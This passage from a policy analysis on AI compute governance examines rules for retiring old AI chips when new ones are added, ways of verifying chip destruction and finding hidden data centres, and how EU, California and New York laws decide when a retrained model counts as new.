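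Choosing the age limit is difficult. Based on the figures above, the owner of an H100 installed at the start of 2024 would lose $18,400 under a four-year limit, $5,400 under a six-year limit and about $700 under an eight-year limit. A limit long enough to cost owners little would therefore change very little about when they retire their chips.

Age is also a poor guide to what a chip can do. The H20 is newer than the H100 but much slower, so an age limit could force out the faster chip first. And an age limit doesn't restrict how many new chips an owner buys, so it would have to come with a cap or an exchange ratio.

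### Retirement on the purchase of a new chip

If buying a new chip triggers the retirement of an old one, owners can choose which to retire, and they will choose those that earn the least. This makes each retirement as cheap as possible, but the rule also works like a tax on new chips.

One GB300 has the TPP of 3.8 H100s. If a company has only H100s and the rule keeps its total TPP constant, it must retire 3.8 of them for each GB300 it adds. It would lose $115,000 in earnings from the retired chips, on top of the GB300's price, which is probably around $50,000. If it made the swap two years later, the lost earnings would be about $40,000.

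The extra cost is smaller where electricity is scarce. A GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so a company with no spare power would have to switch off two H100s to run one even without the rule. The rule would then make it retire only 1.8 more H100s, at a cost of about $55,000.

Many owners would respond by keeping their old chips longer, as the owners of exempted American power stations did. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep total computing power constant, but not if the aim is to get rid of chips that nobody can monitor.

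### Retirement when monitored chips arrive

The natural time to start retiring unmonitored chips is when manufacturers can supply chips with secure built-in monitoring. Owners would then have a deadline to retire chips without it. Nobody knows when that will be. Onni Aarne and co-authors estimated in 2024 that ideal mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure but possibly workable ones could be ready within months. The longer estimate is for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret, if that state would face serious consequences when caught.

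More than a year later, researchers at MIRI knew of no significant progress, so they assumed the two to five years still lay ahead. They cited an estimate that producing new chips with the mechanisms built in would take about four years. They were more hopeful about adding monitoring to existing chips, which they thought could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

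The evidence from 2026 also favours retrofits. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya updated in April, estimates that devices to intercept data entering and leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between chips inside the site would be harder and would probably have to start gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that suitable monitoring technology is one to two years away. Its author may be optimistic, since he has recommended grants to groups building the technology. Nobody has yet shown a complete system working against a determined state.

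If retrofits work, scrapping old chips would be a waste. A rule could let owners either retire a chip or move it to a site with approved monitoring. Only owners who refused both would be forced to retire their chips, and inspectors would want to know which owners had refused a cheap retrofit.

The law would also have to define "arrival". If the deadline ran from the first sale of an approved chip, its manufacturer would have a captive market and perhaps too little stock to supply it. Regulators could instead count from the date when two or more manufacturers can supply a set number of approved chips per year. They could also require monitoring in all new chips straight away and deal with old ones later. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, old chips would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. But there would be just as many of them, and they could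 still train a dangerous model if someone collected enough in one place.

### Plan A's permits

Governments could sell permits instead of choosing a trigger. The best-known proposal is in Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of its scenario *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

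The two countries first locate 98.5% of existing chips, helped by customer records and the size of large data centres, and move them to sites that each side can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories may supply only licensed customers, who need permission to resell the chips.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a cap that lets the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Governments would sell permits to the highest bidder, and the buyers could trade them. The price in the scenario is about $200,000 per robot. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes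 the permits in a survey of ways to spread the income from AI.

Plan A lets computing power grow quickly and is meant to slow improvements in algorithms instead. Its cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents is more than a thousand times the size of the Hopper generation, so it isn't designed to hold the stock of chips level. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario proposed the reverse, which he calls "Plan A*". Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly because chip supply would be tightly limited. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A replacement rule would fit his version much better than the published one.

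### Whether permits would be simpler

Permits to produce chips, like those in Plan A, would not substitute for a replacement rule. They limit how many chips enter the stock each year, but an owner with a permit for a new chip can still keep every old one.

Permits to run chips would come much closer to retiring the least valuable chips first. Suppose a government issues permits for 1 million H100-equivalents, and every owner needs enough to cover the chips it runs. A company that wants to run 1,000 GB300s needs permits for 3,800 H100-equivalents. It could shut down 3,800 of its own H100s, or buy the permits from another company that shuts down about 12,000 A100s. Either way, the total computing capacity in use stays the same, and the chips shut down are the least valuable in the country, whoever owns them.

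This has several advantages over a rule that matches each new chip to an old one. Newcomers can buy permits even if they have no old chips to retire. An exchange ratio shrinks the total only when someone buys a new chip, but if permits last one year, the government can shrink it anyway by issuing 5% fewer the next year. If an unmonitored chip needed twice as many permits as a monitored one, owners would have a reason to replace it even without a fixed deadline.

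Regulators would still have the difficult work of registering chips, converting them into a common unit, and verifying that chips without permits are not running. Governments would also have to agree on the size of the cap. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. China would probably object to the same rule for chips, because the United States has more of them.

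Legislators have little experience with permit markets for AI. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) found that governments rarely use tradable permits outside environmental and natural-resource law. The exceptions include taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences, and few if any of the other proposals have become law. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a trading system for AI, but it aims to reward efficient use of computing power, which would help smaller companies and reduce environmental harm. A system designed for efficiency could count the work done instead of the chips, in which case the number of chips could keep growing.

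If the only aim is to hold one country's total constant, annual permits to run chips look simpler than a replacement rule. Between rival countries, a fixed exchange of old chips for new ones may be easier to agree on, because neither side has to trust the other's permit market.

### Stockpiling before the rule starts

Owners would have months or years of warning before any rule took effect. If the baseline date lay in the future, they would buy as many chips as they could before it. With the world's stock tripling in a year, setting the baseline one year later would allow three times as much computing power. That is a bigger difference than any exchange ratio governments seem likely to adopt would make.

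Regulators could prevent stockpiling by counting the chips each owner had on a date before the announcement, using manufacturers' sales records. But companies order chips and build data centres long in advance, and some would have paid for chips that had not arrived by that date. The Washington negotiators faced the same problem with half-built battleships and settled it ship by ship. A rule for chips could include orders that the buyer had already paid for, as long as the manufacturer's books and the bank records agreed. Counting any signed contract would encourage companies to backdate contracts.

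### Old chips kept as credits

A chip that no longer earns money can still be valuable if retiring it lets the owner add a new one. Owners would store such chips and wait to retire them, much as Chinese steelmakers held on to unused quotas. Storage would cost almost nothing, since a chip takes up far less room than a blast furnace.

Credits could expire if owners don't use them within, for example, 24 months of switching the chip off, which is how long China now gives steelmakers to start construction. Expiry makes the exchange stricter than the stated ratio. If owners retire 10,000 H100-equivalents at a ratio of 1 but use only 60% of the credits in time, they add 6,000, and the effective ratio is about 1.67. To avoid losing credits, some owners would also buy new chips earlier than they needed to, which would speed up the modernisation that some supporters of the rule want to slow.

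### The advantage for large owners

A replacement rule gives existing owners a valuable right to run chips for free. A company with 100,000 old chips can replace them with new ones, while a newcomer with none has to buy the right from a competitor. That right could become worth far more than the chip itself if AI learns to do all essential work. Growiec and colleagues argue that physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, would then be the main limit on growth, and most income would go to its owners.

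Governments could reduce this advantage by auctioning part of the capacity that owners retire, or by reserving some for newcomers and universities. They could also exempt small clusters, as MIRI's draft does for those below 16 H100-equivalents. Large exemptions would let a big company escape the rule by splitting its chips among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count companies under common ownership together.

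### Paying owners to retire chips

Without compensation, owners bear the cost of retiring chips, and an owner who would lose $30,400 by destroying a chip has a strong reason to sell it secretly instead. Alpine Macro describes Chinese demand for AI chips as "insatiable" and expects the black market to keep supplying it. Compensation reduces the temptation to sell, but only if it comes close to what the chip is worth to a buyer.

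The accounting dispute matters here because book value is an easy basis for payment. Suppose a company bought an H100 for $25,000 three years ago. The chip's book value is now $12,500 if the company assumed a six-year life, but zero if it assumed three years. For 4 million chips, the difference is $50 billion. Recent rental prices would be a fairer basis, although owners would want to use the month with the highest prices.

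The money could come from taxpayers, permit sales or a fee on new chips. If manufacturers sold 10 million new chips, a fee of $4,200 on each would cover the $42 billion cost of retiring the Hopper generation in two years. With this fee, buyers of new chips would be paying owners of old ones, though they would often be the same companies.

Payment also attracts owners who were about to retire their chips anyway. In 2009 the US government paid people up to $4,500 to trade in old cars for more efficient ones, and dealers had to destroy the old engines. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that nearly all the extra sales would have happened within about a year without the program. To avoid paying for chips that are already worthless, a government could require proof of recent paid use and lower the payment each month.

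In the United States, the government may have to compensate owners. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes, and owners would probably sue if a law ordered them to destroy working chips. Their case would be weaker if they had to destroy old chips only when they chose to buy new ones.

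## How the retirement of chips could be verified

A company that wants credit for retiring 50,000 chips has to prove that it owned them, that they worked, and that nobody can use them again. Inspectors could check all of this with existing methods. They would have much more trouble showing that the company, or a government, has no undeclared chips.

### Registers and custody

Article V of the MIRI draft is the most detailed set of rules for tracking chips up to their destruction. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register to the coalition's technical body. The register, updated every 90 days, would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Transfers would normally need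 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch any of them. In an emergency, the owner could move chips first and report it as soon as practicable.

A replacement rule would need a stricter register. Every chip needs an identifier, so that an inspector who watches one being destroyed knows which entry to delete. The register should also change on the day a chip arrives or leaves, because updates every 90 days are too slow if an owner can install new chips as soon as the old ones are gone. Owners should get credit only for retiring registered chips, since otherwise they could buy unregistered old chips and hand those in.

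Someone has to be responsible for each chip from registration to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips when they are made and logging every transfer in a central database. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing. A company that sold a chip without recording the sale would therefore stay liable for it, which gives sellers a reason to record sales.

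*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that chip custody systems risk becoming symbolic without routine, credible checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, suggests checking the location and owner of random samples of chips throughout their lives, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could do this by visiting data centres. For American exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an alternative in which the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have to ship those chips to a checking facility at short notice. An owner who had secretly sold a chip would be unable to send it. The same facilities could test and destroy retired chips.

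### Why chips need a test first

Article V counts broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, but it doesn't require anyone to test them first. Testing is largely unnecessary under the draft because destroying an old chip doesn't entitle anyone to a new one. A replacement rule would change that and make dead chips valuable.

Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips, of which 9,000 have failed. The rule requires it to retire 1.5 chips for each equally fast chip it adds. The company destroys 15,000 chips, including all the failed ones, and installs 10,000. The number of registered chips falls from 100,000 to 95,000, but the number of working chips rises from 91,000 to 95,000. Some Chinese steelmakers got a similar result by retiring furnaces that had been idle for years.

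Allowing owners to replace chips that break down might be acceptable if the aim is only to hold the total number of chips at its baseline. The Washington Naval Treaty let navies replace ships lost by accident, and a chip rule could treat breakdowns the same way. But allowing these replacements would defeat a rule meant to shrink the stock.

For the test, inspectors would read the identifier on the die, time a fixed calculation at full speed, and check the memory's capacity and bandwidth. The owner would get credit for the measured performance, not the figure in the manufacturer's data sheet. An owner handing in chips gains by overstating what they can do, unlike fishing-boat owners, who gained by understating their engines' power.

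The chips would be easiest to test while they are still in their servers, because the power, cooling and software are already there and thousands of chips can run the calculation at once. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips they tested are the ones destroyed. They could seal the servers after the test and keep them on camera until destruction.

Chips that fail the test shouldn't earn credit, but then their owners have little reason to hand them in, and stored dead chips can be used for spare parts. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that they can certify the destruction and be sure nobody repairs the chips and uses them outside monitoring. Paying cash takes the chips out of circulation without giving the owner a right to new ones.

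### Destruction and the certificate

The draft requires owners to destroy chips under supervision, using a method the technical body has approved, and to submit a destruction certificate. It leaves the details to an unwritten annex.

For a replacement rule, the certificate would have to list the dies' identifiers, the test results, the time and place, the destruction method and the witnesses, so that an auditor could match it to the register. The method has to break the die, not just the circuit board. The memory should also be destroyed if it counts towards the owner's total. The draft's ban on unauthorised salvage could probably exempt fans and power supplies.

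Inspectors can check little after the chips are shredded, because the debris looks the same whichever chips went into it. Weighing it would show roughly how many chips were destroyed, but not which ones. Nearly all the evidence therefore has to come from the test, the seals and the witnesses.

Watching chips being destroyed reveals little about their owner's work, which is an advantage over other kinds of inspection. An inspector who monitors a working chip may learn what its owner is developing, but a retired chip has no current work on it, and its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Rivals who would never let each other's inspectors near a running cluster might therefore agree to let them watch old chips being shredded.

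### Storage and resale

An owner could instead put retired chips in sealed storage. Under Article VII of the draft, if inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for this kind of monitoring. The agency inspects nuclear sites and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

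Storage makes sense for a trial period, or when the parties think they may want the chips back. But a seal only shows that someone has opened the door and doesn't stop them from doing so. The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and 50,000 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed could do that in under six hours. Reinstalling them would take perhaps weeks, but far less time than building new ones. SALT II kept counting mothballed missiles for much the same reason. Stored chips should earn no permanent credit, and the inspections have to continue for as long as the chips exist.

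Resale abroad is the weakest form of retirement. If an American company sells 50,000 H100s to a foreign buyer and installs the same capacity in new chips, the American total stays level while the world's total grows by 50,000 H100-equivalents. The old chips may end up somewhere without a chip register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By default, their draft allows sales between member countries and bars sales to anyone else. A replacement rule could use the same distinction if a buyer in a member country needed room for the chips under its own limit.

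### How many chips inspectors have to check

If inspectors can't test every chip, they can test a random sample. Suppose a company presents 50,000 chips for destruction and $F$ of the entries are false, meaning that the chip is missing, dead or not the one on the register. If inspectors check $n$ of them, the probability that they miss every false entry is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{50{,}000}\right)^{F}.$$

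To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

$$n \approx 50{,}000\left(1-0.05^{1/F}\right).$$

| False entries | Share of the batch | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | about 30 |
| 500 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 16 | 0.03% | about 8,500 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 47,500 |

Large frauds therefore take little testing to detect. At ten minutes per check, 300 checks would take 50 hours. Finding 16 false entries would take about 1,400 hours, or 18 working days with ten test benches. There is little point in looking for fewer than 16 H100s, because the draft lets anyone keep that many outside monitoring.

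The calculation assumes that the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that the test always identifies a false entry. If the test identified only 80% of false entries, inspectors would need about 370 checks instead of 300 to detect fraud affecting 1% of entries.

An owner could try to keep just a few chips from each batch. If the owner falsifies 16 entries in a batch, inspectors making 300 checks have only a 9% chance of catching it. But if the owner does this with every batch, the chance of getting caught reaches 95% after 31 batches, by which time the owner has kept about 500 chips. The sampling rate effectively limits how many chips an owner can keep over many years, as long as the penalty is severe enough to cover all the earlier batches.

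Thorough checking would also turn up innocent mistakes. If clerks had mistyped 50 serial numbers in a batch of 50,000, inspectors who checked 8,500 chips would find eight or nine of the errors. If a rule treated each one as cheating, disputes would soon make it unworkable. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification and then conducting a focused investigation. If doubts remain, the options they suggest include temporary shutdowns of clusters and partial penalties. The scheme would also need an agreed error rate above which inspectors would check the whole batch.

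### Chips that nobody declared

None of this helps with chips that were never on the register. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of AI agreements into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals into these groups and found that they concentrated on the first, which also includes faked retirements. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

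Production records show roughly how large the problem is. In principle an auditor can subtract:

$$\text{undeclared} = \text{produced} - \text{registered} - \text{destroyed} - \text{exempt}.$$

Exempt chips are those in clusters too small for the register. In practice the answer is a small difference between very large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI estimates that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. A 1% error in that figure is about 200,000 chips, four times as many as in the batch above.

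Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China, while 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had located far fewer chips, since the data centres it had identified held only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. But it worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

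A million chips is 20 times the batch of 50,000. Until governments have a better baseline, they would do better to have inspectors look for those million chips than for the last 16 false entries at the shredder.

Governments could improve the baseline considerably by comparing owners' declarations with several years of sales records collected from chip designers, server makers and distributors, as Scher and colleagues propose. New chips are easier to track because inspectors could follow each one from the factory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, production would stop at any factory where inspectors could not do this.

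Article VI also contains the closest thing in the draft to a replacement rule. It would let the coalition's Executive Council limit annual chip production to a level that allows for the replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion. The council would need to know how many chips actually leave service each year, which it could learn from destruction certificates. But the limit applies to total production, so it doesn't require any particular owner to retire an old chip before receiving a new one.

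### Looking for hidden data centres

A large cluster needs a lot of electricity and produces a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what this looks like from outside at different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
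| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites is conspicuous because its building, which needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, is so small for its cooling equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Joshua Clymer's program for searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed every one below that.

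Power records have similar limits. A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. A 100-kilowatt data centre would also be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Investigators should be able to find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this threshold rests on only one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't think investigators can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals its data centres, though they say sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

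*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide medium-sized clusters of 5,000 chips, each using about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips in total, and developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for the buildings that house them.

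Newer chips make the search even harder because satellites and power meters detect power use, and these chips do more computing per megawatt. A 10-megawatt site full of GB300s would have the computing capacity of roughly 19,000 H100s, assuming the rest of the equipment used power in proportion.

### Inspections and informers

Investigators can usually confirm or rule out a suspected site by going inside. According to Scher and colleagues, a large data centre is immediately recognisable to anyone who enters it. They suggest visiting sites that legitimately use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also proposes random inspections of known data centres, to look for unregistered clusters and check that the registered owners still control their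 older chips. A declared site may be a convenient place to hide undeclared chips, because people already expect it to use a lot of power and cooling. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting data centres during construction, as nuclear inspectors do with new plants, to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

People may notice a secret data centre that satellites miss, since it needs builders, electricians, suppliers and operators, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work partly because none of these needs new technology. How well they work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government that involves only a small, carefully watched group has a fair chance of keeping the secret, and that group could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

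Small clusters would take the longest to find. Scher and colleagues expect to register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although Article V gives countries only 120 days to complete their registers. Under a replacement rule, chips registered late should count as additions and earn no credit. Otherwise an owner could hold chips back and declare them whenever it wanted to buy new ones. An exception for owners who come forward voluntarily in the first few months would probably do more good than harm.

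### What inspectors could do now

Governments could have a working system for declared chips fairly soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a register of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. If governments added tests, seals and witnesses, inspectors would need about 300 checks to be 95% sure of detecting fraud affecting 1% of a batch of 50,000 retired chips, and about 460 to be 99% sure. The main obstacle is political, because owners and governments would have to let the inspectors in.

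Nobody can offer a comparable figure for undeclared chips. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a large site that nobody has tried to hide, but little chance of finding 100 chips in a container. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a faked destruction but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a government that wanted extra chips would hide a cluster.

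New technology could help in two ways, though the hardware is still years from being secure enough to rely on against a capable state. Chips could prove their location by answering timed signals from servers in different places, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Chips could also be designed to slow down unless they regularly received permission to run, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless even if nobody found it.

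Both methods work only on chips that have the mechanism. Manufacturers could build it into new chips, and technicians could add some versions of it to old chips that they can access. An owner who has hidden a cluster of old chips won't give technicians access, so those chips could stay in use until they break down or become too slow to matter.

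## How existing laws and drafts decide that a model is new

Further training can change any of a model's weights, so a model has no equivalent of the chip identifier that survives a repair. A replacement rule for models would need another way to tell when a changed model counts as new. Several laws already contain tests that could do this, though legislators and officials wrote them for other purposes, such as deciding who has to document a model, assess its risks or get a licence to export it. Most of these tests measure the computation used in training.

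One example shows how much the tests differ. A developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and releases the weights. An outside firm then retrains the model three times, each time using $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 30% of the original amount. The total rises to $3.9$, $4.8$ and finally $5.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Recital 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act recognises that people may modify or fine-tune such models into new ones, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. An outside firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality,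 capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that happens, the Commission compares the computation $m$ used for the modification with the computation $C$ used for the original model. The firm becomes a provider if

$$m > \frac{C}{3}.$$

The Commission chose a fraction because retraining a large model takes more computation than retraining a small one on the same data. For many language models, training computation is roughly $6 \times P \times D$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Retraining usually leaves $P$ unchanged, so the test in effect compares the amount of new data with the amount of old. If the model in the example has 400 billion weights, its developer trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The outside firm could use about 4.2 trillion more before it became a provider, and each of its retrainings uses 3.75 trillion.

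The first retraining therefore leaves the firm with the same model. The result of the later ones depends on an arithmetical choice that the guidelines do not settle:

| What the firm compares | First retraining | Second retraining | Third retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retraining with the original training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Each retraining with all earlier training | 30% | 23% | 19% |
| All retraining so far with the original training | 30% | 60% | 90% |

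Only the running total exceeds a third, and it does so at the second retraining. The first row fits the wording better, because the wording refers to a single modification and to the original model. But the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, and a firm would struggle to deny that after adding 60% more training.

If a firm doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it has to use a substitute. For models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, the limit becomes a third of that threshold, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The first retraining is nearly three times that limit, so it creates a new model. The same work on the same weights can therefore count as creating a new model or as modifying the old one, depending on whether the original developer has disclosed how much computation it used.

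Once the firm is a provider, its later training probably can't create another new model. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the one-third test never applies to the original provider. A developer could follow a pre-training run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with reinforcement learning that uses ten times as much compute and still have one model.

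Officials may also have to decide who modified a model. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor, and the developer may keep that control if a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's own online service. Training that a contractor does on the developer's behalf counts as the developer's own.

### What counts towards the third

For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts computation beyond what directly changes the weights, including any used to generate private training data with another model, even if the firm throws some of that data away. Suppose the outside firm spent $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on training and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ on generating examples. The total would be 35% of the original model's computation, enough to make the result a new model. The Commission doesn't count evaluations, failed experiments or training a separate model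 to score answers. It also doesn't count the computation that went into a parent model when a developer uses distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

These totals are estimates, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. If the firm reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 30% of the original, the true figure could be as high as $11.7 \times 10^{24}$, or 39%, which is above the limit of a third. The dispute over the Soviet SS-25 missile involved a similar measurement problem.

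The Commission accepts that computation is only an approximate measure of capability. Its research service published an outside study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract describes two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly. Evaluators can compare the models' overall profiles of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show in the total score, such as when two versions each get 70 questions out of 100 right but fail on different ones. The study also considers indirect measures, such as the computation and data used for fine-tuning, which are closer to the test the Commission adopted.

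In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects outside firms that modify a model to become providers only in exceptional cases. Those that do must document only their modification, not the whole model. However, a firm that creates a new model from one with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

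### What changed in 2026

The one-third test seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which became applicable on 27 July and mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems. The law firm also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, but it is probably describing the same document that the European Commission's *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page dates to 18 July 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

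Under the Omnibus, high-risk systems already in service before the postponed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, generally come under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterwards. This resembles the exemption for old American power stations and could give operators a similar reason to leave old systems unchanged.

### California counts all the training

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Splitting training into small steps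 therefore doesn't keep a model below the threshold.

The model in the example is still at only 57% of the threshold after three retrainings. If the firm continued at the same rate, the eighth retraining would bring the model's total computing power to $1.02 \times 10^{26}$ operations and make it a frontier model. Even then, the firm might have no duties under the Act, because the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use on the model, and the firm's own share would be only $7.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

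The Act has a second test for models already above the threshold. Developers must publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes. The statute also requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but it sets no percentage for what counts as substantial. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This works tolerably for a disclosure law, where the worst outcome is a missing report, but under a replacement rule a developer could define "new" so that none of its models ever qualified.

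An older California law, AB 2013, has a broader test. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to the public, according to the legislative digest of SB 53, hosted by CalMatters. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. If the outside firm released all three versions to the public, it would probably have to post documentation each time. AB 2013 has no computation threshold, so a small but effective round of fine-tuning could also count.

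### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

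The second limit corresponds to far less computation. At $2 per hour for an H100 working at half its rated speed, $5 million buys about $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a twentieth of $10^{26}$. The legislature in effect assumed that a distilled model inherits its parent's abilities, so it considered the parent as well as the amount of training. The EU guidelines leave the parent's training out of the total.

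In the example, neither part of the definition would apply. The original model and all the retrained versions are below $10^{26}$, and a distilled copy would not be covered because its parent model never was.

### Two abandoned rules

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its final text covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Below those amounts, a fine-tuned copy was only a "derivative" of the original. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights, so adding ordinary software around a model would not count.

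SB 1047 set a fixed amount of retraining compute, $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, while the EU uses a third of the original model's compute. The difference grows with the size of the original. SB 1047's limit is about 30% of the compute for an original just above $10^{26}$ operations, but only 3% for an original of $10^{27}$. As developers moved to larger models, a fixed limit would have caused more retrained models to count as new. The SB 1047 limit would not affect the example, because the original model is too small.

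The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), since rescinded, restricted exports of weights from models that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, unless their developers had published them. It also covered some weights produced abroad with controlled chips. Under a note to the rule, these weights remained controlled even after fine-tuning or quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Export officials could require a licence for both the original and the modified model, so they did not need to decide whether the modified one was new.

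### The MIRI draft limits each run

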